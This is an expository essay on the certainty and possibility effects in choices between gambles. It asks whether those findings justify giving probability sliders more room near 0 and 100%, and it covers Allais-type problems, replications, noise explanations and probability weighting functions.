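# The Certainty Effect and the Design of Probability Scales: Sensitivity near 0 and 1

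## What "more sensitive near 0 and 1" can mean

The certainty effect is people's tendency, when choosing between gambles, to give certain outcomes more weight relative to probable ones than the standard theory of rational choice allows. For example, raising someone's chance of a prize from 99% to 100% tends to count for more than raising it from 50% to 51%. The step from no chance to a slight chance also gets extra weight, which is called the possibility effect. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the certainty effect in 1979, building on a choice problem that the economist Maurice Allais had devised in the 1950s.

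Surveys, forecasting sites and risk assessments collect probabilities on a response scale, meaning the slider, line, list or number box on which a person gives an answer. An ordinary slider gives every percentage point the same length. The certainty effect, in which changes near 0 and 100% matter more to people's choices, could be a reason to give the ends more room if the same pattern holds for beliefs. That is a separate question, because the experiments behind the effect recorded which gamble people took, and a slider records what people believe. Someone can believe precisely that something is 99% likely and still go to some trouble to make it certain. The word "sensitive" can blur this distinction because it can describe either choices or beliefs.

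### Expected utility, odds and log odds

A gamble is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes (how much the person values each one), each multiplied by its probability. For a ticket that pays 1,000 dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing:

expected utility = p × u(1,000) + (1 − p) × u(0)

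If p rises by 0.01, expected utility rises by 0.01 × [u(1,000) − u(0)]. This increase doesn't depend on the starting value of p, so the step from 50% to 51% is worth exactly as much as the step from 99% to 100%. This is what economists mean when they call expected utility linear in probability.

People can be averse to risk and still treat probability linearly. Many would take 50 dollars for sure over a coin toss for 100, which is consistent with the theory because the second 50 dollars may be worth less to them than the first. The certainty effect concerns how people treat probabilities rather than how they value money, and no change to the utility of money makes the last percentage point of probability worth more than the fifty-first.

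Expected utility is one way to measure the size of a step in probability, and log odds are another. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, p/(1 − p), and log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The two steps are far from equal when measured in log odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
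| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The nine points from 90% to 99% cover more distance in log odds (2.40) than the forty points from 50% to 90% (2.20). Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%. The step from 99% to 100% is infinite, because log odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

Log odds are useful because they track evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, describes a person who starts at 50% and then receives five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The first piece adds 17 percentage points and the last only about 3, but each raises the log odds by the same 0.69. No finite amount of such evidence would bring the person to 100%, and someone who started at exactly 0%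 or 100% could never move.

The same tutorial compares two gaps of about one percentage point: from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million, and from 11% down to 10%. In log odds, the first gap is 9.2 and the second is 0.11. A reader commenting on the page calls this way of thinking "dangerously misleading", since going from 10^-100 to 10^-99 matters much less than going from 1% to 10%. The reader has a point, because those two steps are nearly the same size in log odds (2.3 and 2.4), but for a fixed prize, the step from 1% to 10% adds 9% of the prize's utility to expected utility, while the other adds practically nothing. Log odds measure how much evidence it takes to move a belief, while expected utility measures what the move is worth to someone with a given stake. Neither measure is a finding about people, so neither can settle how a slider should look.

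The last term, elicitation, means any procedure for getting a person to state a probability. In *Uncertain Judgements*, O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for expressing what experts know about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution. Their examples are the safety of nuclear installations and the risk of terrorist attacks, where experts are almost the only source of good information. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) defines it more widely, to include any person's knowledge and beliefs. The probabilities that matter in the nuclear and terrorism cases are presumably small, so the answers fall near 0, where an ordinary slider is least useful.

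People can express a probability as a percentage, odds, a relative frequency or words. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, argue that the format can help or hinder people in turning a feeling of uncertainty into a number. Their example of a bad match is asking for odds from someone who does not bet. A slider spaced in log odds could cause the same problem, whatever its mathematical merits.

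### Five things "sensitive" can mean

A person can be more sensitive near 0 and 1 in one sense and not in another. There are at least five senses.

A change in probability near 0 or 1 may affect choices more than an equal change in the middle of the scale. A patient might travel an extra hour for a treatment that always works rather than one that works 99% of the time, but refuse the same journey to improve the chance from 50% to 51%. Researchers use choices like these to infer a decision weight, the number that multiplies an outcome's value. The probability weighting function converts stated probabilities into decision weights. In Mueller-Trede (2018), its usual shape represents stronger reactions to changes near impossibility and certainty than to changes in between. A decision weight does not measure belief, because the patient still believes that the second treatment works 99% of the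 time.

A change in probability may feel more significant near 0 or 1, whether or not anyone acts on it. *Log-odds (or logits)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that percentages obscure how trivial the difference between 50% and 50.01% is compared with the difference between 99.98% and 99.99%. The second change halves the chance of failure, while the first barely affects it. These feelings may not show up in the numbers people give. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, points to studies in which nonnumeric measures detected changes in certainty that numeric estimates missed. One suggested reason is that being asked for a number reminds people of the formal rules of probability, which they then try to follow.

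"More sensitive" can also mean better discrimination, the ability to tell neighbouring values apart. A nurse who has seen thousands of operations might reliably rank a complication with a 0.5% chance below one with a 1.5% chance, yet be unable to tell whether some other outcome has a 50% or 51% chance. Whether the nurse's ranking is correct doesn't depend on what the nurse wants or how large the difference feels.

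People may also report probabilities in finer steps near 0 and 1. A forecaster might write 0.5%, 1% and 2% for unlikely events but only 40%, 50% and 60% for events that are about as likely as not. The finer steps could reflect finer knowledge or a habit of writing decimals in small numbers, and telling which requires comparing the forecasts with a record of what happened.

Finally, an error near the ends may cost more. Suppose a bookmaker thinks an event has a 1% chance and offers fair odds on it, paying back 100 dollars for each dollar staked. If the true chance is 2%, the bookmaker expects to pay out 2 dollars per dollar staked and so lose one dollar. If the bookmaker instead thinks the chance is 50% and it is really 51%, the expected loss is only 2 cents per dollar staked. (Near 100%, the larger loss comes from bets against the event.) The difference disappears if every ticket pays exactly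 100 dollars. The bookmaker then charges 1 dollar for the 1% ticket and 50 dollars for the 50% ticket, and the one-point error leads to an expected loss of one dollar on either. So whether an error near the ends costs more depends on how the bets are sold, not on the psychology of the person who made it.

"Near" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the endpoints themselves or to the range close to them. Moving from 99% to 100% reaches certainty, unlike moving from 98% to 99%. If people respond only to reaching certainty or impossibility, a slider needs a clear way to answer "certain" or "impossible", and extra room between 95% and 99% would add nothing. If their sensitivity increases gradually towards the ends, extra room makes more sense.

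### The argument for a finer scale

The case for redesigning the slider can start from the certainty effect and go through four premises:

1. Equal steps in probability count for more near 0 and 1 than in the middle.
2. This is true of people's beliefs and not only of their choices.
3. An evenly spaced scale loses distinctions near the ends that people could have made.
4. Giving the ends more room recovers those distinctions without shifting the answers.

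The conclusion is that probability scales should be finer near 0 and 1.

Experiments on gambles can support the claim that differences near 0 and 1 "count for more" in the sense of affecting choices more. But a slider that loses these differences is a problem only for people who can tell the values apart. The argument therefore needs something to connect the effect on choices with the ability to tell the values apart.

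The argument may also not need the certainty effect. An engineer might believe that one valve fails once in 100 uses and another once in 1,000. If the slider cannot show the difference, it needs more room at the bottom, even if the engineer chooses between gambles exactly as expected utility theory prescribes. The argument depends mainly on the premises about lost and recovered distinctions. A strong certainty effect is not enough by itself, because a designer has no reason to put more space between 1% and 2% for a person who cannot tell them apart.

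Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. To show that equal changes in probability matter more near 0 and 1, experimenters can offer people choices between gambles, change a probability by the same amount in different parts of the scale, and see where preferences change. They usually tell people the probabilities, which makes the choices easy to interpret and also means that people don't have to judge how likely anything is.

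Evidence about beliefs has to come from studies in which people judge how likely something is. In one experiment in *What I Disbelieve* (2026), for instance, 201 people rated their disbelief and belief on a scale from minus infinity (impossibility) to plus infinity (certainty), and the researchers compared these ratings with the probabilities the same people stated. Participants reported their beliefs directly, without choosing between gambles. *Belief Elicitation* (Healy and Leo, 2024) reviews incentive-compatible methods, in which the payment rule makes an honest answer the respondent's best one. But such a rule also makes answering something like choosing between gambles, so the certainty effect could distort the answer even if the underlying belief were evenly graded. Applying results from one task to another also calls for caution more generally. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy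 warns that a preference measured in one context often gives researchers almost no information about behaviour in another. That warning covers only preferences, and going from a preference to a belief is an even larger step.

To show that an even scale loses distinctions, a researcher must show that people can tell certain events apart in some other way, and that the same kind of people don't distinguish those events in their answers on the scale. One experiment in *Shades of Zero* (2025) comes close to this design. Fifty people rated the likelihood of 70 events on a slider without numbers or marks, and the experiment tested whether impossible events and inconceivable ones would get different ratings. Overlapping ratings would suggest that people distinguish the two on some basis other than likelihood, but they could also mean that the bottom of the slider was too cramped to show a difference.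 The ratings alone would not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some of the loss may come from imprecise slider movements. *Touching beliefs*, a study of touchscreen surveys, notes that a respondent who means 50% may stop the slider at 49% by mistake, and it allows a margin of 2.5 percentage points around the common answers of 0, 50% and 100%. The researchers chose this margin rather than measuring it. But if slips of that size are normal, a respondent who means 0.1% and one who means 2% can easily record the same answer.

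Testing whether more room near 0 and 1 helps requires comparing scales on the same questions, preferably with random assignment. Researchers have to check whether the new scale separates events better and also whether it changes the answers, because a slider with a lot of space for tiny probabilities may nudge people towards tiny answers. Gurmankin, Volpp and colleagues (2005) describe the magnifier scale, which enlarges the stretch between 0 and 1%, as a tool developed to reduce elevated perceptions of unlikely health events, and they set out to test whether it lowers them compared with a standard rating scale. A doctor who thinks patients worry too much would want lower answers, but they might be a distortion for a researcher who wants to record what patients already believe. Only an independent standard could show whether they were.

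Readers can also misread a scale with two kinds of spacing. IMI PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, a page from a European project on the safety of medicines, notes that such a scale is linear overall but logarithmic inside the magnifying glass. A reader may therefore think that a fall in risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 is the same size as a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, although the first is ten times as large in percentage points.

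## The certainty effect in choices between gambles

The evidence that changes in probability matter more near certainty began with a questionnaire. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) asked students and university faculty in Israel to choose between pairs of hypothetical gambles. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. Groups in Stockholm and Michigan answered some of the same problems, with similar results.

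| Problem | Safer option | Chose it | Riskier option | Chose it | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for sure | 82% | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% | 72 |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% | 72 |
| 3 | 3,000 for sure | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% | 95 |
| 4 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% | 95 |
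| 5 | One-week tour of England for sure | 78% | 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy | 22% | 72 |
| 6 | 10% chance of the one-week tour | 33% | 5% chance of the three-week tour | 67% | 72 |

Problems 1 and 2 are a version of Allais's choice problem with smaller prizes. Problem 2 removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in Problem 1. Economists call the resulting switch in preference the common consequence effect, or the Allais paradox. Problem 4 divides the chances in Problem 3 by four, and Problem 6 divides those in Problem 5 by ten. The switch in these pairs is the common ratio effect, which also goes back to Allais. The tours in Problems 5 and 6 show that this effect isn't limited to money prizes.

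Kahneman and Tversky also reported that 61% of people made the majority choice in both Problem 1 and Problem 2. This doesn't quite fit their other figures, because if 82% made one choice and 83% made the other, at least 65% must have made both. Most people switched on either figure. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) note in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* that the raw data are lost, so nobody can trace the discrepancy now.

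### The contradiction with expected utility

Let u be the utility of money, with u(0) = 0. Someone who takes the sure 2,400 in Problem 1 must have:

u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides gives:

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500)

But someone who takes the 33% chance of 2,500 in Problem 2 must have:

0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400)

The last two lines contradict each other whatever values u takes, so no attitude to money can explain both choices. Problems 3 and 4 lead to the same kind of contradiction. Taking the sure 3,000 requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 × u(4,000), and taking the 20% chance of 4,000 requires it to be less.

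Problems 1 and 2 also allow a direct comparison of two one-point increases in risk. In both problems, the riskier option offers a 33% chance of winning 100 pounds more, but it raises the risk of winning nothing by one percentage point, from 0 to 1% in Problem 1 and from 66% to 67% in Problem 2. Most people rejected the riskier option in Problem 1, where the alternative was a certain win, but chose it in Problem 2.

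None of these pairs compares 98% with 99%, so they don't show whether sensitivity rises gradually towards the end of the scale or jumps at certainty.

### Risk aversion and losses

Ordinary caution does not explain the choice of a sure 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky tested this explanation by turning the prizes into losses. When the choice was between losing 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% of 95 people took the gamble. A cautious person would have accepted the sure loss, because the gamble is more variable and has a larger average loss (3,200). When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, the preference reversed, and 58% chose a 25% chance of losing 3,000 over a 20% chance of losing 4,000.

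So certainty made a gain more attractive and a loss more unpleasant. This rules out a general liking for certainty, or a dislike of variability, as the explanation. It fits the idea that people give extra weight to an outcome when it is certain, whether it is good or bad.

### The possibility effect

People also violate expected utility theory when neither option is certain. In Problem 7, 86% of 66 people preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000. In Problem 8, the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, and 73% preferred the 0.1% chance of 6,000. The larger prize was twice as big and half as likely in both problems, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both.

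Problem 8 illustrates the possibility effect. Suppose that 6,000 is worth at most twice as much to someone as 3,000, as it is for anyone who values extra money less the more they have. Such a person would choose a 0.1% chance of 6,000 over a 0.2% chance of 3,000 only if a probability of 0.1% carried more than half the decision weight of 0.2%, so that the first tenth of a percentage point counted for more than the second. Another problem tested the first tenth on its own. Of 72 people, 72% preferred a 0.1% chance of 5,000 to a sure 5, although both are worth 5 on average, so a slight possibility can attract people more than certainty does.

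The certainty effect is relevant to the top end of a response scale and the possibility effect to the bottom, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Pseudocertainty

An outcome can get the extra weight without being certain. In Problem 10, Kahneman and Tversky described a two-stage game that had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would get either 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, but had to choose between these before the game began.

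Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, the same choice as in Problem 4. Yet 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000, compared with 35% in Problem 4. They seem to have ignored the first stage, which was the same for both options, and treated the 3,000 as a sure thing. The 1979 paper calls this the isolation effect. Psychologists now usually call it pseudocertainty, because the prize is certain only if the player gets through the first stage.

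Pseudocertainty makes it harder to extend the certainty effect from choices to beliefs. The chance of winning 3,000 was 25% in both versions, as anyone who multiplied the probabilities would have known. If the weight people give a probability depends on the description of the gamble, it can't depend only on how likely they think the prize is.

### Insurance that might not pay

In Problem 9, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine an insurance policy that was only just worth its price. The insurer then offered an alternative, called probabilistic insurance, for half the premium. If damage occurred, there was a 50% chance that the customer would pay the other half and receive full cover, and a 50% chance that the customer would get the half premium back and bear the whole loss. Eighty percent of the students turned down the probabilistic insurance.

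A risk-averse person who follows expected utility theory should accept it. Let w be the person's wealth, x the possible loss, p its probability and y the full premium, and set the utility scale so that u(w − x) = 0 and u(w) = 1. Since full insurance is only just worth buying, it must have the same expected utility as no insurance:

u(w − y) = 1 − p

Probabilistic insurance has three possible results: an uncovered loss (probability p/2, utility 0), a covered loss (probability p/2, utility 1 − p) and no loss (probability 1 − p, with half the premium spent). Its expected utility is:

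(p/2) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × u(w − y/2)

For a risk-averse person, paying half the premium reduces utility by less than half as much as paying all of it, so u(w − y/2) is greater than 1 − p/2. Substituting 1 − p/2 for u(w − y/2) in the formula gives 1 − p, the value of full insurance. The probabilistic policy's actual value is therefore higher than that of full insurance, so the person should prefer it.

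The students' refusal suggests that they valued cutting the risk from p/2 to zero more than cutting it from p to p/2. Kahneman and Tversky point out that many everyday precautions only reduce a risk. A burglar alarm makes a burglary less likely, and new tyres make an accident less likely. Ordinary insurance doesn't remove all risk either, since policies don't cover every loss.

In an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, and you can pay to have one bullet removed. Going from four bullets to three lowers the probability of death by the same amount, 1/6, as going from one to none. Kahneman and Tversky write that most people feel they would pay much more to remove the last bullet, though they give no sample or percentages.

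Under expected utility theory, a player should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none, if money is worthless to the dead. Going from four to three raises the chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6, so it is worth giving up as much as a third of the utility of being alive with one's present wealth. Going from one to none raises the chance from 5/6 to 1, which is worth giving up only a sixth. The player with four bullets will probably die anyway, and so has less reason to save the money.

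### Replication in 19 countries

The 1979 samples were small, with 66 to 141 people for each of the problems above. In the summer of 2019, researchers put 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, and adjusted the sums to local incomes. They left out the problems about tours and probabilistic insurance. The prizes were again hypothetical.

The three comparisons that tested the certainty effect, one of which used losses, gave a significant result in the original direction in every country. The two-stage game also produced its effect in every country. The mirror-image pattern between gains and losses was less reliable. Of the effects measured for individual problems and countries, 77% were smaller than in 1979.

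One of the weaker results was in Problem 4, where 51% of people chose the 20% chance of 4,000, down from 65% in the original. Certainty still made the 3,000 in Problem 3 more attractive, but there was no longer a clear majority for the riskier option in Problem 4.

### When the paradox appears and when it reverses

A faithful replication can show that people still answer the same questions the same way, but not how they would answer different ones. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined this by reanalysing 81 experiments from 29 studies of the common consequence problem. The standard paradox appeared in 38 experiments, and 27 showed no systematic violation. The other 16 showed a reversed paradox, in which most people who violated expected utility theory chose the gamble over the sure prize, but chose the safer option when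 neither was certain.

The certainty effect depends heavily on the size of the prizes. Allais's problem offered a choice between 100 million francs for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Huck and Müller gave problems of this kind to a representative sample of the Dutch population, in one of the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate. When the top prize was hypothetical and worth about 5.7 million dollars, 34% of people showed the standard pattern. The share fell by roughly half, to 15%, when the hypothetical top prize was about 28 dollars, and was similar, at 19%, when prizes of that size were real.

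People's choices also depend on how the gamble divides the probability it takes from the middle prize. Allais's gamble moves 11 percentage points from that prize, 10 to the top prize and 1 to winning nothing. Experiments that split the points about evenly tend to find the reverse paradox. In the most extreme case, 56% of 155 people showed the reverse pattern and 3% the standard one. That gamble carried a 25% chance of winning nothing, so its results are weak evidence about a one-point step away from certainty, but they do show that people don't always favour a sure prize.

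The common ratio effect seems somewhat more robust. Blavatskyy and colleagues found it in 85 of 143 experimental designs, with no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. It was more common when the sure prize was close in size to the gamble's top prize, and when the chances were divided by a larger number. Dividing them by 100 instead of 4 made the standard pattern about 13 percentage points more likely.

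Presenting the gambles as plain probabilities instead of in stages added another 21 points, as one would expect from pseudocertainty. If people ignore a shared first stage, the scaled-down choice looks just like the original, so they have no reason to switch.

Experimenters have mostly chosen the numbers in their gambles themselves, so the share of designs that show the certainty effect depends partly on their choices. That share doesn't estimate how often people would show the effect in decisions picked at random.

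### Could noise produce the common ratio pattern?

People often choose differently when they face the same gambles twice. Graham Loomes argued in 2005 that this randomness could produce the common ratio pattern in people who otherwise follow expected utility theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain how in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*.

Suppose a person estimates the expected utility of each option with some random error and picks the option with the higher estimate. In Problem 3, the sure 3,000 has the higher expected utility by some margin. Problem 4 divides every probability of winning by four, which also divides the margin by four, but the errors stay the same size. The errors therefore determine the choice more often, and the split between the two options moves towards 50–50.

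If the errors follow the logistic curve common in economics, someone who picks the sure 3,000 80% of the time will pick the 25% chance of 3,000 only 59% of the time. An experimenter could mistake this 21-point drop for a certainty effect.

But errors of this kind can't push the split past 50–50. In 1979, only 35% chose the safer option in Problem 4, which is too low for such errors to explain. In the 19-country replication, 49% did, which is almost exactly the lowest share such errors could produce.

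A mixed population can get past this limit if errors can vary freely. Echenique and Tserenjigmid give an example in which two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both problems and the rest prefer the riskier one. If the first group chooses correctly when one option is certain but at random when neither is, the share choosing the safer option falls from two thirds to one third. The majority choice switches, although nobody's underlying preferences violate expected utility theory. This requires one group to make many errors in one problem and none in the other, which is possible but seems contrived.

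In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking people for amounts of money instead of choices. With the numbers from Problems 3 and 4, a person would first say what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what prize, offered with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory, the two answers should be equal. If certainty has a special appeal, the first answer should be lower, because a smaller amount should be enough when it is sure.

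In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic difference in the direction the certainty effect implies. Participants varied a lot, and their valuations helped predict their choices between gambles, so their answers were not just noise. On this evidence, some people have the preference the effect implies and others have the opposite preference.

### The reply and the majority test

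Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute both the noise argument and the valuation method. They object that adding a separate error to each gamble gives the person, at any given moment, preferences that already violate expected utility theory. They prefer a model in which how much the person values the money varies randomly. Someone might want 4,000 more on some days than on others. Dividing the chances by four then shrinks these fluctuations along with everything else, so the split between the options should stay the same. Under this model, the drop from 80% to 59% would count as evidence against expected utility.

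They object to valuations because errors in utility become lopsided when people convert them into money. For a risk-averse person, an upward error changes the stated amount more than an equal downward error. Average valuations can therefore differ between the two questions even if the person follows expected utility theory. Counting how many people give a higher answer to each question avoids this problem but requires an assumption about how the errors in the two answers are related.

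One proposal is to count the effect only when the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one. This test is stricter than looking for any drop in the share of people choosing the safer option, and it considerably changes the results for the 143 common ratio designs.

| What counts as the common ratio effect | Designs showing it | Designs showing the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall in the share choosing the safer option | 79% | Not reported |
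| Standard violations outnumber reverse ones, by a statistical test | 59% | 10% |
| The majority switches | 41% | 7% |

Under the majority test, the standard effect is still about six times as common as its reverse. But when Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the test to the 2024 experiments, they found the standard effect in 10% of cases and its reverse in another 10%.

They attribute the low rate to the prizes and chances used in the gambles. Earlier experimenters usually set the sure prize at 75% to 100% of the gamble's average payout, which makes the choice close enough for a slight preference for certainty to change it. The 2024 experiments covered a wider range. To show how much this matters, Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser with a built-in certainty effect, using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility. The simulated chooser switched in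 the standard direction in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances, or 10.5%.

The simulation explains why a real effect could be hard to find in the 2024 data, but not why the reverse was equally common. The simulated chooser never switched in the reverse direction, and its choices in all the other combinations were consistent with expected utility. The 2024 data therefore contain some evidence against the certainty effect, or at least against this model of it.

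Economists later used response times to separate individual people's preferences from noise, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They found common ratio and common consequence preferences that noise can't explain. But when McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) mapped both effects over many combinations of prizes and probabilities in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, they found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility predicts. They proposed a new model based on a gamble's "upside potential".

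### What survives

The certainty effect is repeatable in particular kinds of choice, most reliably when the prizes are large and hypothetical, the gambles are described as plain probabilities, and the sure prize is worth nearly as much as the gamble. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people overweight certainty. Noise probably accounts for some of the smaller shifts, but it is an unconvincing explanation for the large switches in majority preference reported in 1979.

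Even where the effect is strong, people may be avoiding the chance of getting nothing rather than responding to certainty itself. In Problems 1, 3 and 5, only the sure option guarantees that the person gets something. The loss problems have the same ambiguity, because the sure loss is the only option with no chance of avoiding a loss.

Changing the lowest prize can separate the two explanations. Suppose the gamble in Problem 3 paid 100 when it failed to pay 4,000. The 3,000 would still be the only certain prize, but both options would always pay something. If the sure prize then lost its special appeal, avoiding zero would be the better explanation. Researchers who added choices to test the two explanations have argued for this one. A wish to avoid winning nothing would be a poor reason to redesign a slider, since a person reporting a belief has no prize to lose.

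## Measuring sensitivity with the probability weighting function

Choices like Allais's can show that one step in probability matters more than another, but not by how much. To measure that, researchers estimate a probability weighting function, w(p), which turns a stated probability into the weight it carries in a choice. In prospect theory, the value of a ticket that pays x dollars with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is:

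w(p) × v(x)

Here v(x) is the value a person places on x dollars. Raising the probability from p to p′ adds [w(p′) − w(p)] × v(x) to the gamble's value, so for a given prize the effect depends only on how far the curve rises between p and p′. Where the curve is steep, choices are sensitive to probability. Expected utility theory is the special case w(p) = p, a straight line with a slope of 1.

Every weighting function starts at w(0) = 0 and ends at w(1) = 1, so its average slope is 1. If it is steeper than that near the ends, it must be flatter somewhere in the middle. Most estimated curves rise steeply from 0, level off, cross the line w(p) = p at a probability of about a third, and climb steeply again near 1.

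Economists often say that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. This describes the height of the curve, but sensitivity depends on its slope. At 95%, the typical curve is well below the straight line, so it must climb steeply to reach 1. A person can therefore underweight a 95% chance and still be very sensitive to changes in it.

### The 1992 estimate

The best-known formula for the probability weighting function comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Twenty-five graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford each attended three one-hour sessions and received 25 dollars regardless of their choices. On a computer, each student chose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts. A second set of seven amounts narrowed the range. Tversky and Kahneman used the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected as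 the certainty equivalent, the sure sum worth as much to the student as the gamble.

The median certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of 100 dollars was 36 dollars. If the students valued money in proportion to its amount, a 50% chance would have a weight of 0.36. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the value of x dollars grows a little more slowly, as x^0.88, which makes the weight 0.36^0.88, or about 0.41.

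They fitted one curve to all the probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

An exponent γ of 1 gives the straight line of expected utility theory. Lowering γ makes the line more curved, but only down to a certain value. The students' median exponent was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

For gains, the calculation of w(0.05) uses 0.05^0.61 = 0.161 and 0.95^0.61 = 0.969. Their sum, 1.130, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.222. Dividing 0.161 by 1.222 gives w(0.05) = 0.132, and dividing 0.969 by 1.222 gives w(0.95) = 0.793. The same steps give 0.395 for 45% and 0.421 for 50%. A five-point increase in probability therefore adds about 0.13 to the weight from 0 to 5%, 0.025 from 45% to 50%, and 0.21 from 95% to 100%. The increase from 95% to 100% adds about eight times as much weight as the increase from 45% to 50%.

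The pattern is visible in the students' answers without any formula. These are the median certainty equivalents for a prize of 200 dollars, with the two endpoints filled in:

| Chance of 200 dollars | Certainty equivalent | Dollars added per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1% | 10 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 20 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 76 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 131 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 188 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 200 | 12.0 |

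The two ends of the scale look different. The first percentage point is worth 10 dollars and the next nine about a dollar each, while near the top the increase is already steep between 90% and 99%. With only 25 people and one prize, this difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the two ends are symmetric.

### Discriminability and attractiveness

The 1992 formula has a single parameter, so a change in how curved the line is also changes its height. A formula with two parameters separates them:

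w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

Dividing w by 1 − w and taking logarithms turns this into a straight line in log odds:

ln[w/(1 − w)] = γ × ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln δ

In *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, Richard Gonzalez and George Wu (1999) interpret γ as discriminability, meaning how strongly a person distinguishes one probability from another. When γ is close to 0, the person treats nearly all probabilities between 0 and 1 as the same. They interpret δ as attractiveness, meaning how appealing the person finds gambling in general. Two people with the same γ can respond equally to changes in probability, while the one with the higher δ puts more weight on every chance of winning.

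Calling γ "discriminability" can mislead, because researchers infer γ from choices, which may not show how well someone can tell two probabilities apart.

Gonzalez and Wu also asked 56 students directly which improvements in their chances of winning seemed more significant. Three quarters said an increase from 5% to 10% was more significant than one from 30% to 35%. Only 37% said an increase from 65% to 70% was more significant than one from 90% to 95%. None of these increases starts at 0 or ends at 100%, so the answers suggest that changes start to feel larger before the endpoint. The evidence is weaker for the top of the scale than for the bottom, because if the students had no preference between the upper two increases, a split at least as uneven as theirs would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

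Researchers have fitted several other curves. Tversky and Craig Fox fitted the log-odds formula to the choices of 40 people and found γ = 0.69 and δ = 0.77. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another formula from an assumption about how the common ratio effect behaves when a person has to win several times in a row:

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α]

Prelec sets α to 0.65 to compare his function with earlier estimates, and finds the curves "remarkably close". They look close on a graph, but they differ considerably in how much the decision weight rises near a probability of 1.

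| Step | 1992 formula | Log-odds formula | Prelec's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 0.132 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| 45% to 50% | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| 95% to 100% | 0.207 | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 99% to 100% | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.049 |

All three curves are steeper at the ends than in the middle. But the last five percentage points count eight times as much as the middle five on one curve and only about four times as much on the other two, so any precise figure for sensitivity near certainty depends heavily on the formula.

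### Bounded subadditivity

The common shape can also be defined without choosing a formula. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, call it bounded subadditivity: an interval of probability that touches 0 or 1 has at least as much impact as an equally wide interval in the middle. For an interval of width q at the bottom of the scale, this means:

w(q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p), whenever p + q ≤ 1 − ε

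For an interval at the top, it means:

1 − w(1 − q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p), whenever p ≥ ε′

The boundary constants ε and ε′ rule out comparisons between the two ends of the probability scale. On the 1992 curve, the first five percentage points add 0.13 to the decision weight and the last five add 0.21, so the condition for the lower end would fail if it had to hold up to 1.

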